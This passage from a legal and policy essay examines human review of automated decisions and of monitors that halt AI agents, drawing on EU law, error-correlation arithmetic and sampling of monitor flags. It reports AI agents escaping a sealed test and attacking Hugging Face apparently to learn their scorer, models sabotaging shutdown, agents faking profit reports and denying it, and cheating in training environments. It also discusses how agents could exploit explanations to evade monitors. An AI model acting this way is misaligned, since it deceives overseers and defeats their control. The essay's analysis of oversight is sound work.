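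Better machines may therefore make review harder. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together improved on the stronger partner's results when that partner was the human, but worsened them when it was the AI. The knee study is an exception, since its published outcomes imply that the AI alone was right about 91 per cent of the time, which means the pair beat both the AI and the clinicians.

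Green was right that putting a person in the process guarantees very little, but the later evidence doesn't support the simpler view that people just do what the machine tells them. Laboratory experiments can't test his charge about the loophole because it concerns organisations, though the British employers who described their recruitment software as mere decision support fit it well.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

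EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that make oversight look safer than it is, each with an example. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, polices the EU institutions' own use of personal data.)

| Assumption | Example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot hit a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
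| It will hand unusual cases to a person | The Babylon symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| It does not influence human judgment | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions on mammograms |
| A supervised decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Advisers could not change the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
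| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override the flight software |
| Reviewers have the means to override it | Polish job advisers had little time or guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations made wrong treatment advice more persuasive |
| Oversight makes up for a faulty system | Doctors could not reliably catch unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
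| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a violence-risk score |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of a self-driving Uber was watching television |
| Reviewers have the right aims | Staff on Australia's robodebt scheme had targets for issuing debt notices |

The EDPS picked these failures to make a point, so the list can't show how common they are. A few fit only loosely. In the Tesla crash, for example, no reviewer was checking a decision about a person. The Polish case is closer to the bank's. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

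The row on explanations comes from an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with a short, easy explanation. This doesn't undermine the Court of Justice's requirement to give the person affected an explanation, because that person can check it against what she knows. The supplier, for example, can spot a false statement about when she changed banks. A fluent explanation may simply reassure the clerk, who knows only what is on the file.

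### Someone to blame

In March 2018 the self-driving Uber in the table killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver was too distracted to react in time and that Uber had done too little to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

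The driver had been watching a screen instead of the road and seems at least partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. The bank's clerk could end up in a similar position. If she releases a forged invoice, her name is in the log, but nobody may ever ask who confirmed the hold on a genuine one.

Yet some people want human oversight because it identifies someone who can answer for the decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists this as one reason for oversight, since an AI cannot be liable for anything. The reason is sound only if responsibility goes to whoever had control. It is fair to hold the clerk responsible for ignoring a letter in the file, but the manager who set the monitor's cut-off and the clerk's targets should answer for the rest. Under the GDPR, any fine would normally fall on the bank.

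### Does the reviewer have to be human?

Where EU law requires a human reviewer, its wording rules out a second AI. Article 14 refers to natural persons, Article 22 to human intervention, and the Court of Justice to re-examination by "non-automated means". Even a more accurate model would not qualify, though the bank could use one as an additional check. If the supplier is a company and Article 22 doesn't apply, the bank is largely free to let an AI do the whole review.

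Corrêa and colleagues give two further reasons for the law to require a human reviewer: a person can correct the machine's errors and show empathy. The first reason would be weaker if an AI corrected more errors than a person does. Empathy is harder to replace. A teacher who learns that a failing pupil is caring for younger siblings may extend a deadline that the rules treat as fixed, and a clerk who hears that the supplier's rent is due tomorrow may make a similar exception for her. An operator could instruct an AI to ask about hardship, but the operator would have to foresee which hardships count.

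Other arguments for human review would hold even if AI reviewers made no mistakes. One is that dignity requires an institution to give a person the attention of someone who can understand what the decision means to her, rather than treat her as data to process. The American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be tried for a crime herself, and the clerk may have her own payment held, but an AI faces neither risk.

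In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, argues against a general right to have a human decide. He concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies such a right in all cases: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, and wider harm to society. Human officials make mistakes and have hidden biases too. Huq would instead give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the payments it rates as 80 per cent likely to be fraudulent turn out to be fraudulent.

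Huq argues persuasively against a general right to a human decision. If a machine makes half as many mistakes as the officials it replaces, insisting on officials means more people wrongly lose their benefits. But calibration is measured across groups of cases, so it doesn't protect each individual from error. If a well-calibrated monitor gives each of 100 payments an 80 per cent chance of being fraudulent, about 20 will be honest. The suppliers who received those 20 couldn't complain that the monitor was badly calibrated, but they would still need a person or another system to look at their own evidence.

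The arguments from dignity and exposure to judgment support human review only if the reviewer really judges the case, which their supporters don't always acknowledge. A clerk who confirms whatever appears on her screen could have her own payment held one day, but that doesn't help the supplier if she never thinks about the supplier's case.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

Suppose the monitor and a second AI each miss 10 per cent of frauds. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. But two models that learned from similar data may find the same forgeries convincing. The share that both miss is then:

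*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the rate at which each checker misses frauds, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If *p* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.5, the share of frauds that both checkers miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

| Correlation | Share that both miss | Missed frauds out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | about 6 |
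| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | about 16 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 |

If the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second AI misses 55 per cent of the frauds the monitor misses, although it misses only 10 per cent of all frauds. Together they miss 5.5 per cent. A clerk who misses half of all frauds would be a slightly better second reviewer if her errors were independent of the monitor's, because she and the monitor would together miss 5 per cent.

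Nobody has a general figure for *ρ*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This measure differs from *ρ*, but it is a reason to doubt that a second model is independent. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

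Human reviewers are not independent either once they have seen the machine's answer. The outcomes of the knee study imply that the correlation between the AI's errors and the clinicians' errors was about 0.1 when the clinicians worked alone and about 0.5 when they saw the AI's answer. The share of diagnoses in which both were wrong rose from 2.1 to 3.0 per cent, although the clinicians' total errors fell sharply. So the bank has a good reason to make the clerk record her own view before she sees the score.

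The formula describes a system in which either checker can stop a payment, but in many monitoring chains the second checker sees only what the first has flagged. If a payment stops only when both agree, a fraud gets through when either one misses it. That happens to 19 per cent of frauds if the checkers' errors are unrelated and 14.5 per cent if they correlate at 0.5. However, fewer honest payments are stopped. If each checker wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest payments, both wrongly flag only 1 per cent if their errors are unrelated, or 5.5 per cent at the same correlation. Article 14's rule on biometric matches relies on this effect, and it requires two people to verify the match *separately* to keep their errors unrelated.

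Early tests of AI reviewers in medicine are consistent with this. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports that a second model can improve clinicians' results by withholding predictions that are likely to be poor. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a reviewing AI removed much of the bias from another model's clinical decisions in some categories but left a good deal in others.

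Using a model from another company might lower the correlation a little, but different information would probably lower it more. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of oversight depends partly on whether an error is detectable. A careful forgery may look perfect to anyone who reads only the invoice and the log. A clerk can check whether the supplier really changed her account by phoning her on the number the bank has had for years, but a second AI that reads the same log can't do this unless the bank lets it make the call.

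## Do the reasons for these safeguards apply when the thing judged is an AI?

The clerk who phones the supplier is dealing with a person, but the monitor that held the payment was judging software. Some of the legal safeguards still bind the monitor's operator, because halting an agent can hurt someone. In other cases they apply only by analogy, and only to the extent that the reasons for them also hold for an AI.

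No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a case in which one AI model halted another. The closest rulings concern software that restricted a person's account.

### Where the law applies directly

| What the monitor's output leads to | Article 22 of the GDPR | The AI Act's high-risk category for managing workers |
|---|---|---|
| A company suspends a customer's account | Applies if software alone decides and the loss is serious for her | Applies only if she works through the account |
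| An employer disciplines an employee | Applies if no person genuinely decides | Applies if the monitor is meant for evaluating staff, even if a person decides |
| A bank holds a sole trader's payment | Applies if software alone decides and the delay is serious for her | Applies only if she works for the bank much as an employee would |
| A developer stops a model in a sealed test | Does not apply | Does not apply |

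The rulings on accounts involve "shadowbans", in which a platform hides a user's posts without telling the user. In June 2024 the Court of Appeal in Ghent held that Meta had breached Article 22 by shadowbanning the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that he could not rely directly on freedom of expression, because that right, unlike the GDPR, does not bind a private company.

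A month later a court in Amsterdam applied Articles 15 and 22 to X. The platform's detection system had flagged a tweet by a user called Mekić as a possible breach of its policy on child abuse. He learned that his account had been restricted only when other users told him they couldn't find it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The court ordered X to explain the factors behind the decision, and the European Audiovisual Observatory puts the penalty for failing to comply at €4,000 a day. The restriction was temporary, but in April 2026 the city's appeal court ordered X to give him extensive access to his data (Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*).

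X's software judged something Mekić had posted himself. Suppose instead that a customer's agent does something suspicious overnight and the company that supplies the agent automatically suspends her account. She is locked out because of the monitor's judgment about the agent. The wording of Article 22 seems to cover her if the loss is serious enough, although the SCHUFA judgment leaves some doubt about whether the article applies to decisions that do not assess the person.

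The AI Act's high-risk category for work covers software meant to decide on promotion, dismissal or other terms of work, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour, or monitor and evaluate workers. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a tutoring platform. Its software suspends a self-employed teacher for a month if her score stays below four out of five for three weeks, and later removes her if it does not improve. The Commission treats this as ending a working relationship. Software that automatically removed tutors because their AI agents had misbehaved would probably fall into the same category. The category would not cover suspending an account that someone uses to plan holidays, because that does not affect their work.

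Whether a system falls in this category depends on the purpose its provider intends, so human review does not take it out, even if an HR manager reads every flag. Article 22, by contrast, does not cover a decision that a human has genuinely reviewed.

A monitor that watches coding agents could count as high-risk or not, depending on how the employer uses it. The draft excludes systems that an employer uses only to protect property and company assets. A monitor that looks for sabotage by an agent should qualify for this exclusion if the employer uses it for nothing else. But a manager might want to use its log of employees' requests as evidence to discipline someone. An employer that starts using the monitor to assess staff changes the monitor's purpose and, under the European Commission's reading of the Act, may take on the provider's duties. Using separate models to score the agent and rank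 the employee would not help, because the Commission would treat linked systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

The GDPR and the AI Act lead to different answers for the bank's payment agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. Their entry for agents that check invoices and trigger payments lists the GDPR, because such agents handle data on employees and suppliers. It lists the AI Act's high-risk duties only where the agent assesses creditworthiness. The Commission's draft is not entirely consistent about whether those duties apply when the agent assesses a sole trader. It counts sole traders as natural persons, but one of its examples excludes a credit score for an unincorporated business from the high-risk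 category if the score uses only business data.

### Inside a test environment

Suppose a developer gives a model a programming exercise in a sealed test environment, and a monitor stops the model for tampering with the answer file. Nobody loses anything, so there is no significant decision under Article 22. The AI Act also exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The developer may have good reasons to review the stop, but it doesn't have to explain the stop to anyone.

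A monitor's decisions in a test affect nobody only while the test environment stays sealed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well about 1,200 agents could break into computers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they set up a message board and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. So an operator has to know what an agent can reach, even in a test, before it can show that a monitor's decisions affect nobody.

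### Which reasons need a person?

Where the rules do not apply, the case for copying them depends on their purpose. Perez discusses work by the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who urge lawmakers to decide what purpose a human would serve in an automated system before requiring one. It is useful to ask the same question about the safeguards as a whole.

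A monitor's accuracy needs testing even when it judges an AI, because its errors can still affect people. If a monitor wrongly halts the bank's agent, the suppliers wait for their money, even though the agent loses nothing. Even in a sealed test, a wrong flag can mislead a developer about whether a model is fit to release. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations by AI agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every session would catch every violation.

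Rules on records, reasons and appeals restrain whoever holds the power, so the case for accountability also applies when the thing judged is an AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute. It had restored access worldwide by 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass.

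That decision was formally about two AI models, but it cut off their users for up to nearly three weeks, and those users had no way to assess the reasons. Officials made the decision, not a monitor. However, a company whose monitor can halt customers' agents has a similar power on a smaller scale, and administrative law does not restrain that company.

The chance to answer serves two purposes, and only one of them requires a person. The other is to bring out information that the decision-maker may lack. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the Houston teachers, who could not check their secret scores. An AI agent can also provide such information. If an operator asks why it skipped an approval step, its reply may point to an instruction that the monitor never saw.

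The operator would have to check the agent's reply. Perez describes an experiment in which AI agents, acting as financial staff who faced dismissal, faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied doing so. People also lie at hearings, but they are entitled to a hearing even if they have nothing useful to add. An agent has no such entitlement, so the operator can question it only when the answer might help. The supplier has the best claim to be heard, even though the monitor was judging the agent.

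Limits on surveillance protect private life, and the law does not recognise an AI model as having one. A developer can read everything an agent writes in a sealed test without intruding on anyone. But a log from ordinary use may contain a clerk's questions and a supplier's bank details, and the limits protect both people even when the monitor is judging an AI. Removing names before the monitor reads the log would often protect them without hiding what the agent did. This is harder with a fraud monitor, which may need the account number.

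Respect for the person judged is a reason for these safeguards only if the one judged can be wronged. If a bank wrongly labels the supplier a fraudster, it insults her even if it pays her on time, but it can't insult the agent. It also isn't unfair to the agent to halt it for something it has not yet done, as any monitor that predicts several steps ahead must do. Courts are wary of detaining people based on a prediction, partly because a person may still decide to do the right thing and should have the chance, but an operator has no obvious duty to give an agent that chance.

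This would change if AI systems had interests that matter morally, for example because they could suffer. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for personhood, and ask what US law should do if later systems did. They distinguish between suspending a system and deleting it. If the operator saves the system's parameters and current state, suspension restricts its liberty but does not end its existence, much like dreamless sleep. Deletion would be more like an execution and would need comparable safeguards. The comparison rests on a contested view of what makes an AI system the same individual over time, but it still supports keeping the files, which is a fairly cheap precaution. Anthropic has promised to preserve the parameters of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists, partly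 for the sake of the models' possible welfare. Operators who are unsure whether a model has interests have reason to avoid deleting it unnecessarily, but little reason to hesitate over a reversible pause.

### Missing a danger and burdening a person

Lawyers mostly worry about wrongly burdening someone. People who oversee AI mostly worry about missing something dangerous, so safeguards designed to prevent wrongful burdens might do harm if developers adopted them.

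The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If a court weighs the two mistakes as in the paused-payment example, it should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/(10 + 1), or about 91 per cent. Suppose instead that missing a dangerous agent is 1,000 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. The operator should then stop the agent if the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.1 per cent.

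So copying the criminal standard of proof, or requiring a human to approve every halt in advance, would be a mistake. But the same numbers are a stronger reason to review halts afterwards. An operator that stops agents whenever the chance of danger reaches 0.1 per cent will be wrong about nearly all the borderline cases, and each mistake may leave somebody waiting for a payment or a piece of work. The more readily it stops agents, the more those people need a quick way to get them restarted. The operator also chooses the figure of 1,000, and it can justify stopping any agent by imagining a bad enough disaster. Someone outside the company should be able to question that choice.

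Legislatures and courts have dealt with the fear of missing a danger before. Alexander and Simon point to quarantine and involuntary psychiatric commitment, which let a state confine people who may endanger others, even if they have committed no crime. US courts require clear and convincing evidence for commitment, a lower standard than for a criminal conviction, and the state must release the person once the grounds for confinement no longer exist.

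Even a serious danger does not excuse every careless stop. A day after its order on Mekić's data, the Amsterdam court ruled on his paid subscription to X. *Shadowbanned on X* reports that the court found one of the platform's terms unfair because it let X suspend paid services for any reason and without notice. X argued that its software was meant to prevent the spread of child abuse material, but the court did not accept this as a justification.

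### Explanations that an agent could exploit

An explanation could help an agent evade the monitor, just as it could help a fraudster. An agent told in full why it was stopped might avoid the same signs next time, and developers might later train new models on text that includes the explanation. The Hugging Face incident supports this worry. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and outside investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the software that scored them worked.

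Perez considers this a new problem for laws on stopping machines. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests because people had programmed them to, but a capable agent may work out how to evade a test without being shown. It can also corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it.

However, the law already allows information to be kept from the subject if an independent body can see all of it. A court can examine a trade secret that the person never sees, and German tax offices may conceal how they select returns. Secrecy should be easier to justify when the subject is an AI agent, because the explanation is usually owed to someone else. The bank can tell the supplier that her new account number caused the hold, and tell the agent only that the payment has not gone through.

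The separation is imperfect because a customer whose agent has been halted may paste the explanation into her next instruction. The operator can limit the damage by telling her which facts mattered in her case and withholding the cut-off and the other signs the monitor checks for.

A company cannot rely on these precedents if no independent body examines its monitor. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence required to justify a stop. Without such access, a company that hides its monitoring methods from agents also hides them from anyone who could judge whether those methods work.

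### Too many decisions and too little time

Reviewing cases individually seems unworkable when a monitor scores millions of sessions and an agent can finish its task before anyone opens the log. This problem is one reason Kolt has doubts about monitoring AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find the AI Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems that companies intend to run largely without humans.

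Blycha and colleagues suggest making the legal judgment in advance. Before the agent starts work, people write clauses that state what it may and may not do. Software that the paper calls a "legal interlock" then checks each act against those clauses before the act takes effect, at the agent's speed and even if the connection to its operators is poor. Lawyers review the clauses during drafting, and periodic audits account for changes in the agent's abilities or surroundings.

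This works well for anything the drafters can foresee. The bank could, for example, forbid payments to a new account number until someone has phoned the supplier. But the interlock does not restrain conduct that the clauses leave out, as the paper acknowledges. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that when a designer omits something important from a system's objective, the system often pushes the omitted thing to an extreme. An agent told only to keep as much cash as possible in the bank might pay every small supplier on the last legal day. Operators use monitor models partly to catch conduct that nobody thought to forbid, so advance rules can reduce but not eliminate the cases that need individual judgment.

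Speed is a weaker objection than volume, because software can stop an agent without waiting for a person. Perez gives the example of aircraft whose flight-control software can take over from the crew to keep the plane within safe limits. A monitor can likewise pause an agent at once and then call someone. People must still be able to reverse what the software did.

An operator with too many scores to review them all may still be able to review every suspended account, because most sessions lead to no decision that burdens anyone. If it can't, it is probably suspending too many accounts or employing too few reviewers, both of which it can address.

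### Could procedure protect a dangerous system?

Delay could give a dangerous system time to resist. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of runs. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message into the model's standing instructions made most of them more likely to resist. The situations were artificial, and the models may have recognised them as tests. In a benchmark of more realistic tasks, the rate for resisting shutdown was about 16 per cent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. That is still high enough that warning an agent before stopping it is a bad idea.

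The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, also worry that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to switch them off. Alexander and Simon answer by applying the balancing test from *Mathews v Eldridge*. A reversible suspension does the system little harm and may prevent a catastrophe, so the law could allow it before any hearing. In their scheme, a trusted AI without rights of its own, such as the "Scientist AI" Bengio has proposed, would suspend the dangerous system. A board of humans and AI systems would then review the case, and a representative the suspended system had chosen in advance would speak for it.

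Alexander and Simon add that a system with a credible promise of review would have less reason to resist being switched off. This is speculative because it assumes that the system has stable interests and believes the promise. The scheme could also recreate the problem it is meant to solve. They suggest that the government might have to justify continuing a suspension at regular reviews, so a board could order a restart merely because the government's evidence was weak. They accept that some risk would remain.

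With today's agents, delay is more likely to come from people. A firm that depends on an agent may go to court to keep it running. The firm's losses may justify compensation or help finding a replacement, but they should not entitle the firm to keep a dangerous agent running while the court decides.

Legal rules can also make it easier to stop an AI system. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nothing had stopped the system. Reported incidents are not a random sample, so the true share could be quite different. In cases such as deepfakes and fraud, when a stop had been possible, the usual obstacle was that nobody had clear authority to order one. In cases involving physical harm or AI agents, the obstacle was more often a lack of technical means. A rule that gives a named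 person the power to stop a system would remove one common obstacle, but such rules are rare. Of the forty laws, policies and other governance documents that Perez examined, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI, and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may restart.

Rules on authority also protect an agent's owner. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut itself down. The agent did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges, all without checking who he was.

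## What review does each level of decision need?

Review should increase with the seriousness of the decision, as the European Court of Human Rights' safeguards and the requirements under Canada's impact levels do. Retiring an agent is one of the most serious steps an operator can take, but the agent that obeyed a stranger's shutdown order deleted its own files without anyone checking the order first. Operators retire agents rarely enough that a person can check each order, whereas a person can't approve every line that software writes to a log.

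The operator has to know what its agent can do, and to whom, to judge that weight. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should start by listing every action the agent can take outside its own software, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects. They describe an invoice-handling agent that extracts the data, checks it against purchase orders, sends the invoice for approval and triggers the payment. Wrongly stopping the agent at any of these steps can leave the supplier unpaid.

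In the tables below, prior review happens before a decision takes effect and later review happens afterwards. The second table labels the support for each row as "law" (a rule that directly binds the operator in the cases named), "analogy" (a rule written for someone else) or "inference" (a judgment that no legal rule supports).

| Decision | Review | Reviewer | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
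| Record | None for single entries; a yearly check of the logging as a whole | Compliance officer | Deletion date fixed in advance | What the log holds and who has opened it |
| Flag | Later, by sample | Analyst | Flag lapses after 30 days unless a person confirms it | Score, monitor version, outcome |
| Open the record to a human reader | Prior for a search aimed at a named person; otherwise later, by sample | Someone outside the reader's team | Before the reading | Reader, time and reason |
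| Block one action | Later, on request or when a deadline is near | The user; a clerk if other people lose by it | Before the action is due, normally the same day | Action, reason, result |
| Pause | Later, in every case | Someone with the power to restart the agent | A few hours | Start, cause, conditions for restarting |
| Revoke access | Prior, with a pause in the meantime if the danger is urgent | A manager who did not raise the flag | A few days if a pause is in force | Evidence, the user's reply, reasons |
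| Withdraw permanently | Prior | Two people, one from outside the team that runs the agent | None, because the agent can stay paused | All of the above, plus the agent's files |
| Clear a case without action | Later, by random sample | Someone who did not clear it | Monthly | Who or what cleared it, and why |
| Change or switch off the monitor | Prior | A human other than the requester | Before the change; a switch-off ends by itself | Old and new settings, requester, approver |

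| Decision | Whom the operator tells | Who can appeal | Closest precedent | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Staff, users and suppliers, in a general notice | Anyone whose data the log holds | GDPR | Law for personal data |
| Flag | Its own reviewers | The person concerned, if the flag stays on her file | *SCHUFA*; German tax selection | Law if the flag largely settles a serious outcome; otherwise analogy |
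| Open the record to a human reader | Staff, in advance | The employee or other person named | GDPR; *Big Brother Watch* | Law for personal data; analogy for the second approval |
| Block one action | The user at once; a third party if she will lose by it | Both | Article 22; upload filters | Law if software alone decides and the loss is serious; otherwise analogy |
| Pause | The user, and anyone kept waiting past a due date | Both | Uber; *Barchi*; *Mallen* | Law for a person's own livelihood; otherwise analogy |
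| Revoke access | The user, with reasons | The user | Uber; Platform Work Directive | Law for many workers' accounts; otherwise analogy |
| Withdraw permanently | Every customer, in advance | Customers, on timing and replacement | Canada's level IV | Analogy; the appeal is an inference |
| Clear a case without action | Anyone harmed, once the harm comes to light | Whoever loses by it | German random samples | Analogy |
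| Change or switch off the monitor | Auditors and the staff who rely on it | Any of them | EU passenger criteria; French rules on algorithms | Analogy; the separate approver is an inference |

The time limits are all inferences. Article 12 of the GDPR gives a controller one month to respond to a request under Article 22. The controller can extend this by two months for complex cases, but even one month is too long for a supplier whose rent is due on Friday.

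The reviewers differ because no one person can see every kind of fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into at least three layers: people who stop or correct individual outputs as they appear, people who watch the system's behaviour over many cases and redesign it, and people who enforce regulations and contracts. In the bank, these would be the clerk, the engineer who maintains the monitor, and the compliance officer. The paper also argues that an organisation must assign these jobs explicitly. Otherwise, the clerk may be held responsible for a monitor cut-off that she has no power to change.

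### Storing, flagging and reading

Storing a log entry has no immediate effect on the supplier, and having a person review each entry would intrude on her more than storing it does. It makes more sense to check what the log collects, who can open it and when the software deletes it. If the log names a clerk or a sole trader, the GDPR already requires the operator to inform them, collect only the data it needs and keep it no longer than necessary.

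Early deletion protects the people in the log, but it can destroy the only evidence of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had got into real systems during security tests. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. A six-month deletion rule would have erased those transcripts. Test logs usually contain little about living people, so a developer can keep them for years, but it should remove names from logs of office work much sooner.

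A flag needs little review if it only sends a session to a reader. If it stays on the supplier's file and raises the score of her next invoice, it counts against her, so it should lapse unless someone has confirmed it. The operator should record which version of the monitor raised the flag, because the bank must be able to rerun the invoice through that version before it can tell the supplier that her old account number would have passed.

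Reading a session is a bigger step, because a person sees what the clerk typed and what the supplier charges. A flag or a place in a random sample is reason enough to open a session. A manager who wants to look through one employee's sessions without either reason should need a colleague's agreement first, by analogy with the Strasbourg court's rule on search terms tied to an identifiable person.

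### The cost of reading the flags

An example with invented figures shows why operators add a second automatic filter between the monitor and the human readers. Agents run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The filter keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, and a person needs ten minutes to review each flag.

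| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions sent to a reader | 900 | 855 |
| Harmless sessions sent to a reader | 9,990 | 999 |
| Total flags to read | 10,890 | 1,854 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 46% |
| Reading time | 1,815 hours | 309 hours |
| Harmful sessions that nobody reads | 100 | 145 |

If the million sessions are a week's work, the operator needs about 45 full-time readers without the filter and eight with it. That gives a company a clear reason to buy the filter, but it also means that no person will see another 45 harmful sessions that the monitor caught.

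Whether the filter is worth using depends on the harm it misses. Reading the 9,036 discarded flags would take 1,506 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost about $60,000, or $1,340 for each of the 45 harmful sessions among them. An operator looking for minor breaches of its terms of use could reasonably save the money. If each of the 45 is a $50,000 fraud, the filter saves $60,000 in wages but exposes the bank to $2.25 million in losses. Hiring people to read the discarded flags would then be well worth the money even if they recognised only half the frauds.

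### Where to take the random sample

An operator that keeps the filter has to check the flags that the filter discards. A random sample of everything that no person has read works badly for this, because harmful sessions are much rarer among those the monitor never flagged than among the discarded flags. The 989,110 sessions that were never flagged contain 100 harmful ones, or about one in 9,900. The 9,036 discarded flags contain 45, or about one in 200.

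Reading 600 of the discarded flags takes 100 hours and should turn up about three harmful sessions, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Reading 1,000 of the unflagged sessions takes 167 hours and has only about a 10 per cent chance of turning up any. Finding none would be weak reassurance, because even if nearly 3,000 unflagged sessions were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time.

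So the operator should sample discarded flags and unflagged sessions separately, and read a far larger share of the discarded flags. It should still review some unflagged sessions because they contain most of the missed harm. A sample of 1,000 is unlikely to catch rare events, but if the monitor overlooks a kind of misconduct that occurs in one session in a hundred, the sample will contain about ten examples. To test for rarer dangers, the operator has to plant harmful sessions and count how many the monitor catches.

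Anthropic's enlarged search for break-ins had the same two-stage form, and its first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic presumably knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

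An outsider's request was a better test. Anthropic had to hand over everything to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and while gathering the material it discovered transcripts that the people running the search had missed.

### Clearing a case

A reader who dismisses a flag also makes a decision, but nobody is likely to complain about it, because the agent carries on and the user is pleased. If the reader was wrong, the harm may come months later, and perhaps nobody will connect it with her.

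Reviewers face more pressure to clear cases as their workload grows. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a human had to decide on each one the monitor flagged. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some of those flags. The company froze all changes to the environments for about a month in April. It flagged more than a tenth of them for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and restored each flagged environment only after fixing it. In August it was tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

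Stricter criteria help only if somebody checks how readers apply them. The reader should write a line explaining each dismissal, and a colleague should reread a random sample of cases without seeing the first reader's answers. Confirming and dismissing should take about the same effort, because people tend to choose the quicker option.

Courts may soon give more guidance on missed harm. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. They also point out that published incidents make similar harm easier to foresee, so an operator will find it harder to claim that it could not have expected the harm. An operator that has sampled its cleared cases at least has evidence that it checked for missed harm.

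### Blocking an action and pausing an agent

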